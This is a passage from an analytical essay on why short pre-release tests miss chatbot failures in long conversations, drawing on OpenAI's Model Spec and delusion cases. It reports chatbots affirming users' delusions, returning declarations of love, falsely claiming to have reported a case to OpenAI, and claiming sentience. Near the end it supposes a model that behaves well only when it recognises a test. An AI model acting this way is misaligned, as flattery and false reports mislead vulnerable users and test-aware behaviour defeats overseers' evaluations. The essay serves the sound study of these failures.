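In a small study, *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) used simulated users to present delusional claims to several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. In conversation, the models affirmed claims that they correctly criticized when shown them in isolation. When told to be honest, a model objected explicitly but drifted back to agreeing within a few turns. Luthra suspects that the models were continuing their own earlier agreement, but did not test this. The isolated replies showed that the models could recognize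 these delusions, but anyone who read only those replies might have wrongly assumed that the models would keep challenging them.

Anthropic's results for suicide and self-harm also support the third premise, because three Claude models scored almost the same on single messages but differed widely over whole conversations.

### How much a pass is worth

Some invented numbers make "weak evidence" more precise. Suppose half of all models behave well in long conversations, and 95% of those pass the short tests. If 80% of the models that behave badly in long conversations pass too, then

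P(behaves well in long use | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The pass has raised the probability from 50% to only 54%. A failed test says much more:

P(behaves badly in long use | fail) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.80

Short tests are therefore still useful for rejecting models. If a model mishandles the first message from a suicidal user, its developer can reject it without testing how it handles the four-hundredth. A pass counts in a model's favor only if badly behaved models often fail. If only 20% of badly behaved models passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model behaves well to 83%.

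### Misalignment, product design or vulnerable users

The developer's published standard provides a test of one half of alignment, whether the model behaves as its developer intends. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 27, each rule has a level of authority. No developer or user can override a root rule. A user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, while the context alone can be enough to override a guideline. Much of what chatbots did in the documented conversations conflicts with these rules:

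| What chatbots did | Rule in the Spec | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Assured Allan Brooks more than fifty times that his discovery was real | Do not affirm or escalate ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress | Root |
| Returned users' declarations of love | Do not engage in a relationship that undermines the user's human ones | Root |
| Told Brooks they had reported his case to OpenAI | Be forthright about capabilities and actions | User |
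| Claimed to be sentient | Make no confident claims about being conscious or not | Guideline |

The second row depends partly on the effect on the user, but one of OpenAI's examples of a violation is a reply that returns a user's romantic feelings and suggests an exclusive bond. The rule against sycophancy is at user level, so a user can override it by asking for flattery. Brooks did the opposite when he asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up. The Spec also forbids a model from letting its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules. A chatbot that affirms a delusion because it did so earlier seems to break that rule too.

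OpenAI published this version after Brooks's conversation ended, so the table doesn't show that the company broke a promise to him. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and it concedes in the October version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the standard. By that standard, much of the behavior in these conversations was misaligned.

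These failures don't show that the models meant any harm. Jared Moore, who led the study of chat logs from 19 users, blames a miscalibrated social calculus more than "the evil AI" in Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 Spec distinguishes misaligned goals from execution errors, and these failures are hard to place in either category. Luthra's models had the knowledge to criticize a delusion, but nothing suggests that they had a goal of deluding anyone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the October 2026 version puts both categories under failures that originate with the model, and would have preferred to keep them separate. The distinction helps predict what a model will do elsewhere. A model that has learned to seek approval might also tell a manager that unfinished software works, whereas an isolated mistake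 gives no reason to expect that.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's product decisions contributed to these failures. The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI tracked return visits and, unlike Microsoft in 2023, did not limit conversations to a few turns. It also acknowledges that when ChatGPT shortens a long history, the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

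Testing the model alone is therefore not enough to judge whether it is aligned. Kirgis and colleagues found that the same model could behave differently on ChatGPT's website, and they point out that researchers almost never test the website or app that people use.

A fault in product design can cause misalignment. OpenAI's product decision to add users' ratings to the training rewards probably helped make the model sycophantic. The lack of a break reminder is a different kind of fault, because adding one could protect a user without changing the model's replies.

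Nicholls and colleagues list psychotic and mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation and disrupted sleep among the circumstances in which AI-related delusions have arisen, but they also mention people with no psychiatric history. A user's vulnerability can help explain why one person develops delusions and another doesn't, but not why GPT-4o and Claude replied so differently to the same messages from Lee. A rule against encouraging mania applies only when someone shows signs of mania, so a developer can't use the person's mania as an excuse for breaking it.

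### A model that follows the standard and still does harm

In one of the Spec's examples, a user writes, without any sign of distress, that television newscasters can read his thoughts. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model calls this interesting, mentions that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what he was thinking. If the user is distressed, OpenAI wants a firmer reply that suggests he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts.

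Suppose this man writes about the newscasters every evening for two months and always gets a reply like the first one. He starts logging broadcasts, at first to look for the counterexamples the chatbot asked about. He is cheerful throughout, so he never gets the firmer reply. By the end he spends his days watching the news and has stopped going to work.

Sixty evenings of polite interest arguably escalate his belief, which a root rule forbids. But each example OpenAI gives under its rules on delusions, real-world ties and sycophancy consists of one message and one reply. A model judge that compared each of the sixty replies with those examples would probably pass them all. Under the Spec's section on mental health discussions, the model also "should never change or quit the conversation", which discourages it from steering him away from the subject.

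If the model followed the standard, it behaved as its developer intended but not in the user's interest, so it meets only half of the definition of alignment. Because the fault is in the standard, a test that grades replies against it won't reveal the fault, however long the conversations are. Testers would need other evidence, such as clinicians' own judgment of the replies or a study that follows what happens to users.

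A bad outcome alone does not prove that the standard is at fault, because the man might have become ill whatever the chatbot wrote. The standard is at fault only if OpenAI could have foreseen that a different response would be better. In this case, OpenAI could have foreseen that it would be better, for example, for the chatbot to mention by the tenth evening how much of the man's time the newscasters were taking up and ask whether he had talked to anyone else about them.

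OpenAI's 2026 revision leaves more room for such a response. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, a model that optimizes for immediate approval fails people in cases they did not anticipate, while one that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. OpenAI says the model should raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but leave the decision to the user.

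This would justify speaking up on the tenth evening. It gives less guidance about what to do if the man listens, disagrees and carries on, because he may be losing the ability to reflect on the belief. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

### Whether only a public release could have revealed the failures

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI can therefore say that it didn't run such a test, but it can't use the much stronger defense that no test could have found the problem.

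Testing for delusional spirals was also possible, since neither Spiral-Bench nor the Lee experiment needed a company's private data. To check whether its safeguards weakened, OpenAI could have put a long conversation before the messages about suicide that it already used in its tests.

Both tests benefited from hindsight, though, because researchers created them after learning from the first news reports what to look for. A team in 2024 would have had to choose among many imaginable failures. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That is a reasonable excuse for not anticipating a three-week conversation about a mathematical formula, but a poor one for not testing for sycophancy, which OpenAI's published rules already covered. Published rules give a developer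 a finite list of behaviors to test.

The stronger defense is most convincing for emotional reliance. If a chatbot gradually displaces someone's friends over a year, the harm takes about a year to observe, and tests with simulated users can't show it because those users have no friends. A developer could pay 1,000 volunteers to use a new model for a month before release, but a group that small would probably include few or no severe cases. Also, no one could have known in advance how many people would confide in ChatGPT every night.

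Developers therefore needed real use to learn how common the harms were and how they developed over many months, but not to learn that the models would endorse a delusion or that their safeguards could weaken. Even when real use is necessary, a developer can start with a limited number of informed volunteers instead of a public release and, with their permission, have someone read their conversations.

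### The dispute over learning from deployment

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI argued for learning from deployment. It wrote that its tests would not catch everything, and that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems and understand what matters to users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) develops this into a method. The company gives a limited group access, monitors what the model does, pauses or reverses the deployment when something goes wrong, and turns the failure into a new test before expanding access. OpenAI found that doing better on tests derived from real incidents also led to safer behavior in use. One might add that delaying release denies a useful product to people it would help.

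Critics object that OpenAI learned these lessons through harm to ChatGPT users who had not agreed to the risk. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later called the lack of an announcement a communication error. People who join a drug trial are told the known risks beforehand and monitored for harm, but most ChatGPT users had neither protection. Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) welcomes the company's August statement but doubts its sincerity, citing a history of putting profit before safety. The title goes further than OpenAI did, since the company admitted that its safeguards could fail but did not accept that ChatGPT had caused any death.

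Consent would not have solved everything. A company cannot warn people about a danger it hasn't discovered, and few would notice another paragraph in the terms of use. A user also cannot consent for people outside the conversation, a problem raised by the Suzanne Adams estate's suit.

OpenAI's 2025 releases did not meet the conditions the company set out in 2026. The April update went to the general public, OpenAI was not yet monitoring conversations for psychological distress, and the rollback restored a version that was also too sycophantic.

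The critics are therefore right about 2025, but that doesn't rule out learning from deployment, because some harms will appear only in real use. How much developers should be allowed to rely on it depends on how quickly they would notice a harm and how many people it would reach before they did. So far, companies have mostly decided this themselves. According to Stanford HAI, Moore and colleagues want lawmakers to treat alignment as a public-health issue, with standards for flagging sensitive conversations, more openness about safety training and clear rules for responding to a crisis.

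### Models that work alone for hours

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods had revealed failures that its existing pre-release tests missed. The argument from short tests applies to such models too, in some ways more strongly. A chatbot receives a new message from a person before each reply, whereas a model that works alone for six hours fills its context mostly with its own output. If it makes a mistake in the first hour, it may build on that mistake for the next five. There may also be nobody reading its output as it works, while a chatbot's user normally sees each reply as it arrives.

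OpenAI now says that a test should reflect the tasks a model will face and how long they take. The company also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training for better retention kept a model aligned for longer. This is some evidence that training on longer tasks can help preserve safeguards, though OpenAI did not test whether the same training would help a chatbot talking to someone in crisis.

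The likely causes of the chatbot failures may not apply as well to long tasks that a model does on its own. A model repairing software overnight has no lonely user to please, and it may go wrong for reasons that never arise in a conversation, such as a restriction that prevents it from finishing the task. A good record in 500-turn chats would therefore be weak evidence about six-hour tasks, just as a good record on single messages is weak evidence about long chats.

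The chatbot failures also reveal little about faults that a model might conceal. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported his case, but an OpenAI employee who read the conversation could have seen that the claim was untrue. The praise, the declarations of love and the claims to be sentient were just as visible. Pre-release tests missed these failures because the tests did not recreate the conditions in which they occurred, or because nobody was grading for them. Longer tests and better grading can fix those problems.

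Long-conversation tests would not necessarily expose a model that recognized when it was being tested and behaved well only then. Such a model could pass a 500-turn test as easily as a single-turn one, and its transcripts might contain nothing suspicious. The 2025 conversations offer no evidence that any chatbot was doing this, but they do not rule out a future model doing so.
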